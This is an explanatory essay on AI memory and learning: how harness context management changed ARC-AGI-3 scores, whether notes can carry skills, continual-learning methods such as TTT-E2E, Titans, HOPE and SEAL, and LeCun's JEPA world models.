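The test consists of small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player makes one move per turn, by pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that the designers considered only games that at least two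 of them finished. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately different. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the private games.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes. For each level it completes, it gets

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is that of a typical person who finished the level. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25 per cent and a model that needs 100 would score 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and ARC Prize stops a run that uses five times the human number. A score of 63 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model solved 63 per cent of the games. A model that finished every level with 26 per cent more actions than people would score about the same.

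When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent on 24 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited this jump to stronger logical reasoning.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders give a different explanation for the company's low score, based on a review of the model's attempts. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters.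 That limit leaves room for at most about 42 frames of 4,096 cells each, and one level in a public game alone takes about 50 actions.

Bigio and Sanders then kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output. The scoring formula squares efficiency, so a model could triple its score just by taking about 40 per cent fewer actions. But GPT-5.6 Sol also finished more, completing all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored 48 per cent on these games.

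ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. That reply is also disputed, and according to The Decoder, the disagreement is about whether the harness used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra. Its standard harness lets the model choose which visible notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, in per cent:

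| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two headline numbers, 62.7 and 99.9, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. The adapter runs were also 3.66 times faster and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels.

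TNW points out that many reports compared Astra's score of 99.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7, which is still a very large gain.

Since the weights were the same, Astra evidently had the ability to work out these games, and the standard harness kept it from using much of that ability. Memory is the obvious explanation, and the odd result at low effort supports it. Astra did twice as well with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort. This may be because, with reasoning off, the model works through the problem in its visible reply. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a prompt under which the whole reply carries over to the next turn. At low effort, some of that work would move into the private reasoning, which the harness discards.

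The top row also suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain all of the gain. With reasoning switched off there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7. At that setting most of the gain probably came from a fuller record of the game, better summaries, or something else in the way the adapter presents the conversation. OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so Astra has had less training under conditions like those of the standard harness. ARC Prize cannot inspect the hidden state, and separating these causes would require runs that change one setting at a time.

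Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, all in November 2026. These scores may rely on the companies' own context management, so they may not be comparable with the series that began at 0.50. The same table lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at only 5.81, although that model solves 94.5 per cent of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

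### Whether memory needs a new design

The Astra result supports the view that memory is the main bottleneck. Changing what the model could carry forward added 36 points at maximum effort, more than going from low to high effort on the adapter could have added. But the result counts against the remedy that people with this view usually propose. OpenAI got the improvement by keeping and summarising text and reasoning, without having to add a new kind of memory to the network or change its weights between games.

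Memory was not the only limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, using its own context management, scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra, a better model with a similar memory, scored 98.6 per cent on the harder private ones. Astra also got much further with the poorer memory of the standard harness, where the best score rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in about five months.

A sceptic might object that the software, rather than the model, did the reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* raises this worry about harnesses designed for particular games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored nothing without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University, but in another game it scored nothing either way. Researchers had developed such harnesses while looking at only three of the games. The Provider Adapter is more general, because it manages any long conversation. ARC Prize expects general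 ideas of this kind to move from outside software into the models that companies sell, as chain of thought did. Once that happens, it will be hard to say whether the memory belongs to the model or to the system around it.

Results from the games don't show how well this approach works over months. The designers wanted people to finish a game in about 20 minutes, and its rules never change. An assistant that handles 10,000 customer conversations of 2,000 tokens each produces 20 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 20 times. To become an expert on those customers, it would have to notice which solutions keep failing and for whom, then find that knowledge again at the right moment. That depends on retrieval and note-taking over a much longer period, where small losses have more time to build up. The case for a new design is stronger here, but it rests mostly on what should go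 wrong in theory, while the evidence from shorter tasks favours building systems around existing models.

### Whether notes can carry a skill

A note can record a fact, such as a customer's address, but a skill is harder to write down. People who want models to change their weights often argue that experience is more than a collection of instructions.

Astra's notes recorded objects, positions, unfinished plans and the rules the objects followed, in a shorthand that the model made up for each game. One entry listed three changes to moving parts in the order to make them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of language models, saw this as vindication. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that he had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems with symbolic models of the world, and that the important unknown was how robust this ability is.

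Code is an even better way to store a procedure. In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. Such a program carries out the procedure the same way every time, and another model can run it without having learned the game.

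The software company Agno tested whether one model's experience can help another. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 per cent after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the benchmark's games. Also using manuals from GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 scored 89 per cent, Claude Opus 5 scored 59 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50, though the last two had not finished their runs. The spread suggests that how much a manual helps depends on how well the model reading it can follow it.

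This doesn't show that the manuals transferred skill, because they covered the same 25 public games that the second model then played. A list of winning moves would have worked just as well. ARC Prize has released a program that has no skill but scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human moves. To show that notes transfer skill, researchers have to change the task after the model has written them.

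A robot benchmark by Artificial Analysis comes closer to this. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model got five practice runs per task with a simulated humanoid robot and could save instructions for itself. It was then tested in scenes with a different layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71.0 points out of 100. All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but they had persistent trouble with grasping. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

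Notes may be able to convey a strategy but not the feel of picking up a plate. The controls could also explain the result. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five of ten attempts to all ten, with no change to the model. Testing the same models without their saved instructions would show how much the notes contributed.

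Notes may also preserve skills better if the system tracks which notes work. MemRL, a method from early 2026, stores past episodes, uses feedback to learn how useful each one was, and favours the useful ones when it retrieves. It beat ordinary retrieval on four benchmarks with the model's weights fixed. But the model still has to reread its lessons each time it needs them, and each one takes up room in the context window. People also start a new skill by following instructions, but with practice they stop needing them.

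## Learning that changes the weights after training

Some skills may be impossible to pass on through notes. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student. Nobody learns to play, however good the notes become. He argues that users can teach a language model only in this way, because conversations don't change its weights.

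### The case for learning on the job

Patel had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast with language models. He rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he had no lasting way to coach them to do better. If he rewrote a bad paragraph himself and showed it to the model, its suggestions for the next one got better, but the gain disappeared when the session ended. Summaries of the session didn't reliably preserve it. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

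He concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, the existing models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He also thought that solving the problem would suddenly make models much more valuable, because copies of one model could do different jobs and pool what they learned, which employees cannot do. He estimated a 50% chance that a model would be able to learn office work as easily as a person by 2032.

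Jerry Tworek wants to change more of the system than Patel does, who would be satisfied by a fix that added one missing ability and left the rest of training alone. Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years, saying he could no longer do this kind of fundamental research there, and founded Core Automation. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is developing learning algorithms to go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as architectures that scale better than transformers. Tworek is betting that the whole approach can be improved, but the launch announcement describes these aims without including any results.

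### Longer contexts and new releases

Amodei doubts that models need to learn on the job to transform the economy. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because most of what a programmer has to know is written in the code. Amodei took this as support for his view, because a model can read in one sitting what a new employee takes six months to absorb. It remains unclear whether the same applies to jobs where the important knowledge is not written down. For video editing, Amodei expects a model to study past interviews, old edits and audience comments, and to question the staff.

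He said learning within the context window is like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-lived. A million tokens, he said, is as much as a person reads in days or weeks. He regards longer windows as an engineering problem of storing the keys and values and training on texts of the right length. He also said Anthropic had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

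By then Patel rated the models at perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips. If his two ratings are comparable, the models improved at his tasks in eight months without learning anything from him, but he still couldn't train them as he would an employee.

New model releases could also replace some learning on the job, since each can include more recent data. But Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) point out in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that even a chatbot retrained every hour would be the same model for every user at any given moment, whereas people learn from their own lives. Frequent retraining can keep a model up to date on events such as elections, but the model won't learn one editor's taste unless that editor's work is in the training data.

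In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that companies' custom-built exercises for teaching models to use software are pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close. He doesn't consider that practice with many programs might teach a model to cope with unfamiliar ones, which Amodei says is the purpose of the exercises.

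Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants to push scaling as far as it will go, but thinks human-level AI will probably need one or two more breakthroughs. He has named continual learning among the abilities current systems lack.

### Why new training can erase old skills

The obvious way to make learning last is to keep running gradient descent on whatever the model encounters. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which a model with two weights is enough to demonstrate. Its output is

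y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 1. In task B, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 0. Both weights start at zero, and training on A gives w = (1, 0). The model then wrongly answers 1 on B. Both inputs in B are 1, so gradient descent on B lowers both weights by the same amount until they add up to zero, at w = (0.5, −0.5). The model now gets B right, but it answers 0.5 on A instead of 1.

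The model could represent both tasks, since w = (1, −1) solves A and B exactly. Gradient descent didn't reach this solution because the examples of B contain no information about A. Training on a mixture of both tasks would reach it, which is one reason developers prefer to retrain on old and new data together. Changing only w₂, which A doesn't use, also leads to (1, −1) and doesn't require the old examples.

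In a language model, billions of weights each take part in many tasks, so it is much harder to know which ones are safe to change. A network of a given size can also store only a limited amount, and once it reaches that limit, learning something new means losing something else.

How serious this is depends on what the changed weights are for. A model might change some weights to compress one long document, then restore them afterwards. It might also change weights to retain new facts after the document is gone, or to make a lasting improvement at a kind of work. People call all of these continual learning, but a method that restores its weights after every document doesn't accumulate changes over months.

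### A transformer that trains on its input

The method that Tandon and colleagues developed, TTT-E2E, is for compressing a long document. They introduce it with a transformer that has no attention at all, so it can see only the current token when it predicts the next one. As it reads, it makes a prediction, sees the actual token, and adjusts its weights:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

ℓₜ is the penalty for the prediction at token t, and η sets the size of the step. This is ordinary pretraining continued on the user's document. Information about earlier tokens survives in the changed weights, although the model can no longer see the tokens themselves.

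Doing this with a normally trained model helps only slightly. Normal training looks for weights that predict well as they are, but here the weights are about to change. The researchers therefore choose the starting weights W₀ to minimise the average loss with the updates included:

L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Each Wₜ₋₁ depends on W₀ through all the earlier updates, so training has to calculate how a change in the starting weights would affect every later step. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. In the small example, meta-learning made the model without attention perform almost as well as one with full attention.

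The full method makes one update per 1,000 tokens, because updating after every token is slow and unstable. Attention covers the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model can see text that it hasn't yet trained on. Updates change only the small networks that process each position separately, and only in the last quarter of the layers. Those layers also get a second network that stays fixed during use, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. This is the same idea as leaving w₁ alone in the example above.

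Tandon and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion weights, training the largest on 164 billion tokens. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, a transformer with the 8,000-token window had the highest loss of all the methods they compared. Adding TTT-E2E gave it the lowest loss, slightly below that of full attention, and it processed the text 2.7 times as fast as full attention did.

"End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context" describes long context as a problem of continual learning "rather than architecture design", and one of its experiments supports this. On texts of 8,000 tokens, an ordinary transformer with 760 million weights had a loss of 2.827. The modified network had a loss of 2.825 with weight updates switched off and 2.805 with them on, so nearly all of the gain came from the learning method. The architecture still matters, though, because the method relies on the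 attention window and on having enough weights to update. When the researchers updated only one or three of the 24 layers, the model did worse than full attention on longer texts, but it kept up when they updated six.

The lead over full attention is harder to interpret, because TTT-E2E is already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before it has made any updates. At that point the two models do the same calculation and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a fixed model's weights have to suit everything that might follow, while their model's weights only have to suit the next 1,000 tokens. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), which proposes a rival method, finds that the gap in the published curves stays about the same over the first 8,000 tokens. So the updates seem to keep the model from falling behind once text leaves the attention window,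 while much of its lead comes from better starting weights.

The model also loses exact details. In a test of finding a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99 per cent of the time and TTT-E2E 6 per cent. The attention window covers 6.25 per cent of such a text, so the model seems to have found the passkey only when it was still in that window. The same model without the updates scored 7 per cent. The updates evidently captured things that help with prediction, such as the style and subject of a book, but not a string that nothing else in the text depended on.

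Meta-learning makes training slow. With the current software, training takes 3.4 times as long as with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training. Tandon and colleagues think developers could avoid most of this extra time by starting from an ordinary pretrained transformer, but they left that for future work. They tested only base models. Their code is public, but no independent team seems to have repeated the main results.

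Later work has improved parts of the idea. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports a related method that still finds over 90 per cent of passkeys in texts eight times as long as those it trained on. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model pick out the relevant passages before training on them, and finds that the choice of passages matters a great deal. The model therefore has to find the right passage before it can learn from it, which is the problem retrieval systems already face.

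### Titans and storage by surprise

*Titans* (2025), from researchers at Google, puts a small network M inside the model to serve as its memory. As in attention, each token produces a key k and a value v. The memory learns to return the value when given the key, so its error is

ℓ(M; k, v) = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this error is what the researchers call surprise. If the memory returns 0.9 and the right value is 1, the gradient with respect to its output has size 0.2. If the right value is 5, it is 8.2, so the memory changes about 41 times as much. The full update is

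Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; kₜ, vₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S carries some of the surprise forward, so the memory also stores what comes just after an unexpected event. θ sets how strongly the memory responds to new surprise, η how long earlier surprise lasts, and α how quickly old contents fade.

Surprise in this sense isn't the same as importance. A random serial number is hard to predict even if no one ever asks for it, and an unsurprising sentence may matter later. The model has to learn settings that handle such cases as well as possible on average.

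Although M consists of weights, it works much like the state of a recurrent layer. Tandon and colleagues note that replacing the memory network with a single matrix in the basic form of this approach gives DeltaNet, the predecessor of the layers in Olmo Hybrid. Titans can therefore be described either as a model that learns during use or as a recurrent layer with a more complicated state.

The memory on its own found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens 80.2 per cent of the time. A version that also used attention found it 97.4 per cent of the time, and an earlier layer that trained on its input found it 4.4 per cent of the time.

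In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) independently rebuilt Titans from its description because Google had not released the code. They found the description ambiguous. They tested their version on filling in missing words, forecasting time series and recommending products. It didn't always beat established methods, which they attributed to splitting the input into chunks, but adding the memory module consistently improved on attention alone. These results support the memory module, but they don't cover the long-text tests that made Titans well known.

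### Nested Learning and HOPE

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, try to make some changes last longer than others. They point out that an ordinary transformer in use has only two speeds. What attention takes in changes with every token, while the weights never change. Their model, HOPE, adds speeds in between by arranging several small networks in a chain. Network ℓ collects its updates and applies them once every C_ℓ tokens:

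θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − Σ η∇L(θ_ℓ; xₜ)

The sum runs over the C_ℓ most recent tokens. If three networks update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, for example, then over a million tokens the fastest updates 1,000 times and the slowest ten times. If new material overwrites something in a fast network, a slower one may still hold it. In some versions the fast network restarts from values that a slower one has learned, so it can recover what it lost.

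HOPE combines this chain with a modified form of Titans. Pretraining fixes how Titans turns a token into a key and a value, but in HOPE, additional small memories produce the keys, the values and the learning rate, and these memories all change as the model reads. Behrouz and colleagues therefore describe HOPE as a model that modifies itself.

To test continual learning, the researchers converted Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion weights to HOPE and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one set of tests, the models sorted customer questions and encyclopedia entries into up to 150 categories, with new categories arriving over time. HOPE did better than an unconverted Llama model with the same extra training, and better than two methods designed to prevent forgetting.

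They also had the models learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English from material in the context. The unconverted model could do this when it learned each language separately, but when it learned one after the other, its performance dropped almost to what it could do from pretraining alone. HOPE with three extra levels of memory, after learning them in sequence, nearly matched the unconverted model's scores from learning them separately. This is good evidence that a range of update speeds reduces interference between tasks. But the experiment covered only two languages, while six months in a job would involve hundreds of lessons in no particular order, some of which contradict earlier ones.

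Behrouz and colleagues also trained models from scratch, the largest with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. HOPE averaged 58.0 per cent on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a transformer. After fine-tuning for the task, a small HOPE model could answer questions about texts of up to 10 million tokens. However, it was worse than a transformer at finding exact details:

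| Test with 16,000 tokens | Transformer | HOPE | HOPE with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one hidden number | 94.2% | 78.2% | 94.4% |
| Find the right one of several similar entries | 61.4% | 14.8% | 60.8% |

The version in the last column keeps ordinary attention and adds the chain of networks. It recalls details about as well as the transformer, so adding memory at several speeds doesn't require removing attention.

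HOPE's advantage in ordinary language modelling doesn't come mainly from its chain of networks. Removing the chain raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) from 12.24 to 13.04, while keeping the chain but holding constant the way the model produces values raised it to 13.90. The chain is meant to make learning last, so these results don't count against it, but they do mean that HOPE's general test scores are weak evidence of continual learning.

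*VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying part for images and adds controls to keep the updates stable. No other group seems to have published a replication of the language results. Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting is not solved, and regard it as a natural consequence of compressing experience into a limited network. They also classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because the model loses what it learned once the text is gone. This was true of TTT-E2E as tested. Its changed weights could be saved for the next conversation, but Tandon and colleagues didn't test whether the model would still work after many such conversations.

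### Adding facts that last

In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues tested a way to add facts permanently by changing only weights that other knowledge hardly uses. Their method, sparse memory fine-tuning, needs a model with a memory layer, which contains a very large table of trainable rows. Each token reads only a few rows, and the model learns which ones to read instead of using a fixed formula, as DeepSeek's Engram lookup table does.

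When a new fact arrives, the method counts how often the model consults each row while processing it, and compares this with how often the model consults the same row on ordinary pretraining text. A row that nearly every text uses is left alone, even if the new fact uses it heavily. The update changes only the rows with the highest score for

frequency on the new fact × rarity in ordinary text

In the two-weight example, this rule would pick w₂. Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights and then tested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent when they updated all the weights and by 71 per cent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. With sparse memory fine-tuning it fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

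This is the most direct evidence that forgetting can be greatly reduced while facts are added to the weights. Still, an 11 per cent loss would be serious if it recurred with every batch of facts. The method also suits facts better than skills. A fact such as a date of birth can be stored in a few rows, but learning a better way to edit video would probably affect much of what the model does.

SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT, lets a model write its own training material. After reading a passage, the model writes out facts that follow from it, and software fine-tunes the model on these notes. Reinforcement learning then rewards the kinds of notes that led to better answers. In one test, a model with 7 billion weights answered questions about passages it could no longer see. It answered 33.5 per cent correctly after training on the passages themselves, and 47.0 per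 cent after it had learned to write its own notes and trained on those. This was slightly more than it scored with notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

SEAL's method is closer to how a student learns, since the model restates the material in a form it can use. But it had no special protection against forgetting, and the model's performance on earlier passages declined as it learned later ones. The method is also slow, because judging a single set of notes means fine-tuning the model and testing the result, which took 30 to 45 seconds.

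### Skills that last

Zweiger and colleagues also used SEAL on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, where it learned to choose how to train itself on the examples in each puzzle. A model with 1 billion weights solved 72.5 per cent of a small set of puzzles chosen to be easy, compared with 20 per cent before it had learned to make these choices. The weight changes for each puzzle applied only to that puzzle, but the model kept the better way of adapting that it had learned before the test.

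The table compares what each method has achieved so far.

| Method | Largest model | Compressing a long document | Facts that last | Skills that last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | 3 billion weights | Good prediction, poor recall of details | Not tested | Not tested |
| Titans | 1.3 billion | Good, with some loss of details | Not tested | Not tested |
| HOPE | 8 billion | Up to 10 million tokens after fine-tuning | Categories added in stages | Two languages in sequence |
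| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | Not its purpose | Yes, with an 11 per cent loss elsewhere | Not tested |
| SEAL | 7 billion | Not its purpose | Yes, with forgetting | Only a better way of adapting |

All these results come from the methods' own developers, except for Di Nepi and colleagues' experiments with Titans. The models are also small. MiniMax M2 has nearly 30 times as many weights as the largest of them.

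None of the experiments tests what Patel asked for. In such a test, a model would work with one person for months, lose access to the old conversations, and then have to do new work of the same kind better than at the start. It would also have to keep its other abilities and outperform an identical model that had only kept notes. Without that comparison, success wouldn't show that the weights had to change. The case for changing them therefore rests on the limits of notes and context windows. The experiments show that temporary learning works and that forgetting can be reduced in small models.

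Lasting changes would also create the safety problem that *In-Cell Learning* raised, because a model that keeps learning is no longer the one its developer tested. If a method restores the weights after each document, testers have a fixed starting point, although an unusual document could still train the model into behaviour they never saw. If the changes persist, each customer's copy becomes a different model, and testers learn less and less about the others by testing one. Amodei has suggested that leaving out continual learning might be one way to make AI systems safe.

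## Learning by predicting the world or by acting in it

Changing a model's weights during use doesn't change what it learns from. TTT-E2E, for instance, still learns by predicting the next token. LeCun wants models to learn instead by predicting how the physical world changes, mainly from video. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton want models to learn from the consequences of their own actions.

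### LeCun's case against predicting words

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs. At a conference in July 2026, he explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He accepts that they are useful, especially for writing code, but The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He thinks they learn the structure of language without learning what it describes, and that real intelligence starts with action rather than words.

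He often supports this with a calculation. If a child's optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But this figure counts raw data, and Finzi and colleagues found that most of the information in an image can be random detail.

LeCun agrees that most of an image isn't worth predicting. A model that predicts pixels has to predict every blade of grass in a field. If a ball might roll left or right, the model minimizes its expected error by predicting a blurred average of the two. He therefore wants models to predict a more abstract description of the scene.

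### How a JEPA learns

His method, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the method to more than a million hours of video. For each clip, training works as follows:

1. Software cuts the clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. An encoder E turns the visible part, x, into embeddings.
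3. A predictor P receives these embeddings and markers m for the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts an embedding for each hidden block.
4. A second encoder Ē processes the complete clip, y, and produces the embeddings that P should have predicted.
5. Gradient descent changes E and P to reduce the difference.

The loss, counted over the hidden blocks, is

‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. If the exact position of each blade of grass is unpredictable, the encoder can leave it out of the embedding. Despite the name, a JEPA needn't replace the transformer. E and P are both transformers in V-JEPA 2, and the difference from a language model lies in the data and in what the model predicts.

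Letting the model leave things out has a risk. Suppose both encoders give the same vector c for every video, and the predictor always outputs c. The loss is then zero, although the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, which *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes as all representations converging to a constant vector. It can happen because a JEPA produces its own targets. A language model can't collapse this way because its target is the next word in the text.

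V-JEPA 2 reduces the risk by treating Ē's output as fixed during each update, so gradient descent can't move the target towards the prediction. Ē's weights are a running average of E's, so they change slowly. This works in practice, but a constant output would still get a perfect score.

Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a more direct safeguard in *LeJEPA* (2025). They dropped the second encoder and added a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a distribution with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. They argue that this shape is best when nobody knows how the embeddings will later be used.

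Checking the distribution of embeddings in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so the penalty checks it along one random direction u at a time. Across inputs, the values of u·z, where z is an embedding, should follow a standard normal distribution. The average of e^(itu·z), where i is the square root of −1, should then equal e^(−t²/2) for every t, which is about 0.61 at t = 1. If the encoder has collapsed, u·z is the same for every input, so the average has magnitude 1 and the penalty is high.

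Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the penalty doesn't achieve this shape in practice. They also think this shape is the wrong target, because it requires a vector's length and direction to be independent, while the prediction part of the loss ties them together. Their method controls length and direction separately, and it matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Collapse now seems manageable, but researchers still disagree about what good embeddings should look like.

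LeCun's complaint that language models learn only statistical patterns also applies to some extent to his own method, JEPA. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves that training one kind of JEPA is equivalent to compressing a table of which observations occur together under which actions. These patterns are still statistical, though they include actions and come from the world rather than from writing.

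### Planning with a robot arm

A world model predicts how actions change its surroundings. To build one, Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor takes the current embedding and a movement of the arm, and predicts the next embedding.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. Software proposes 800 random movements, and the model predicts where each would lead. The software scores each movement a by

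‖ẑ(a) − z_g‖₁

where ẑ(a) is the predicted embedding and z_g is the embedding of the photograph. It then draws new proposals close to the best ones. After ten rounds the robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

The researchers compared this with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recordings of robots at work. Neither model had any training data from the two test labs. The table gives the average success rate, with ten attempts per task in each lab.

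| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

The researchers also tested Cosmos, which predicts future video frames, in one of the labs. It took 4 minutes to choose a movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never succeeded at picking up and placing an object. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites the difference in speed as an advantage of planning with embeddings. V-JEPA 2 also evaluated ten times as many movements, so it was about 150 times as fast per movement evaluated. But Cosmos has 7 billion weights, so its size probably explains part of the difference.

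The robot also had human help. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Planning far ahead remained difficult because each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate. LeCun has long criticized language models for the same problem, but predicting embeddings doesn't remove it.

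### Larger world models in 2026

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, dealt with some of these limits by making the predictor much larger. They trained models with 22 million to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error followed

L(C) = A C^(α − γ ln C) + E

where C is the computation used in training, E is the error that more computation can't remove, and the other constants come from the fit. With γ at zero, this is an ordinary scaling law. The extra term lets the rate of improvement change with scale.

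RoboJEPA can plan from a single photograph of the end result. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion weights and more than 10²² training operations could do tasks in which the arm has to handle an object before the scene starts to resemble the end result. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The encoder mattered as well as size, because the models scaled predictably with the encoder from V-JEPA 2.1 but not with the one from V-JEPA 2.

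Other results show that video leaves out information about touch that helps robots handle objects. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) trained a model on videos of hands and some touch measurements, and a robot using it grasped and lifted the object in 43 of 50 test scenes. With V-JEPA 2.1, the robot succeeded in 27, and in one failed attempt it gripped harder than the test allowed.

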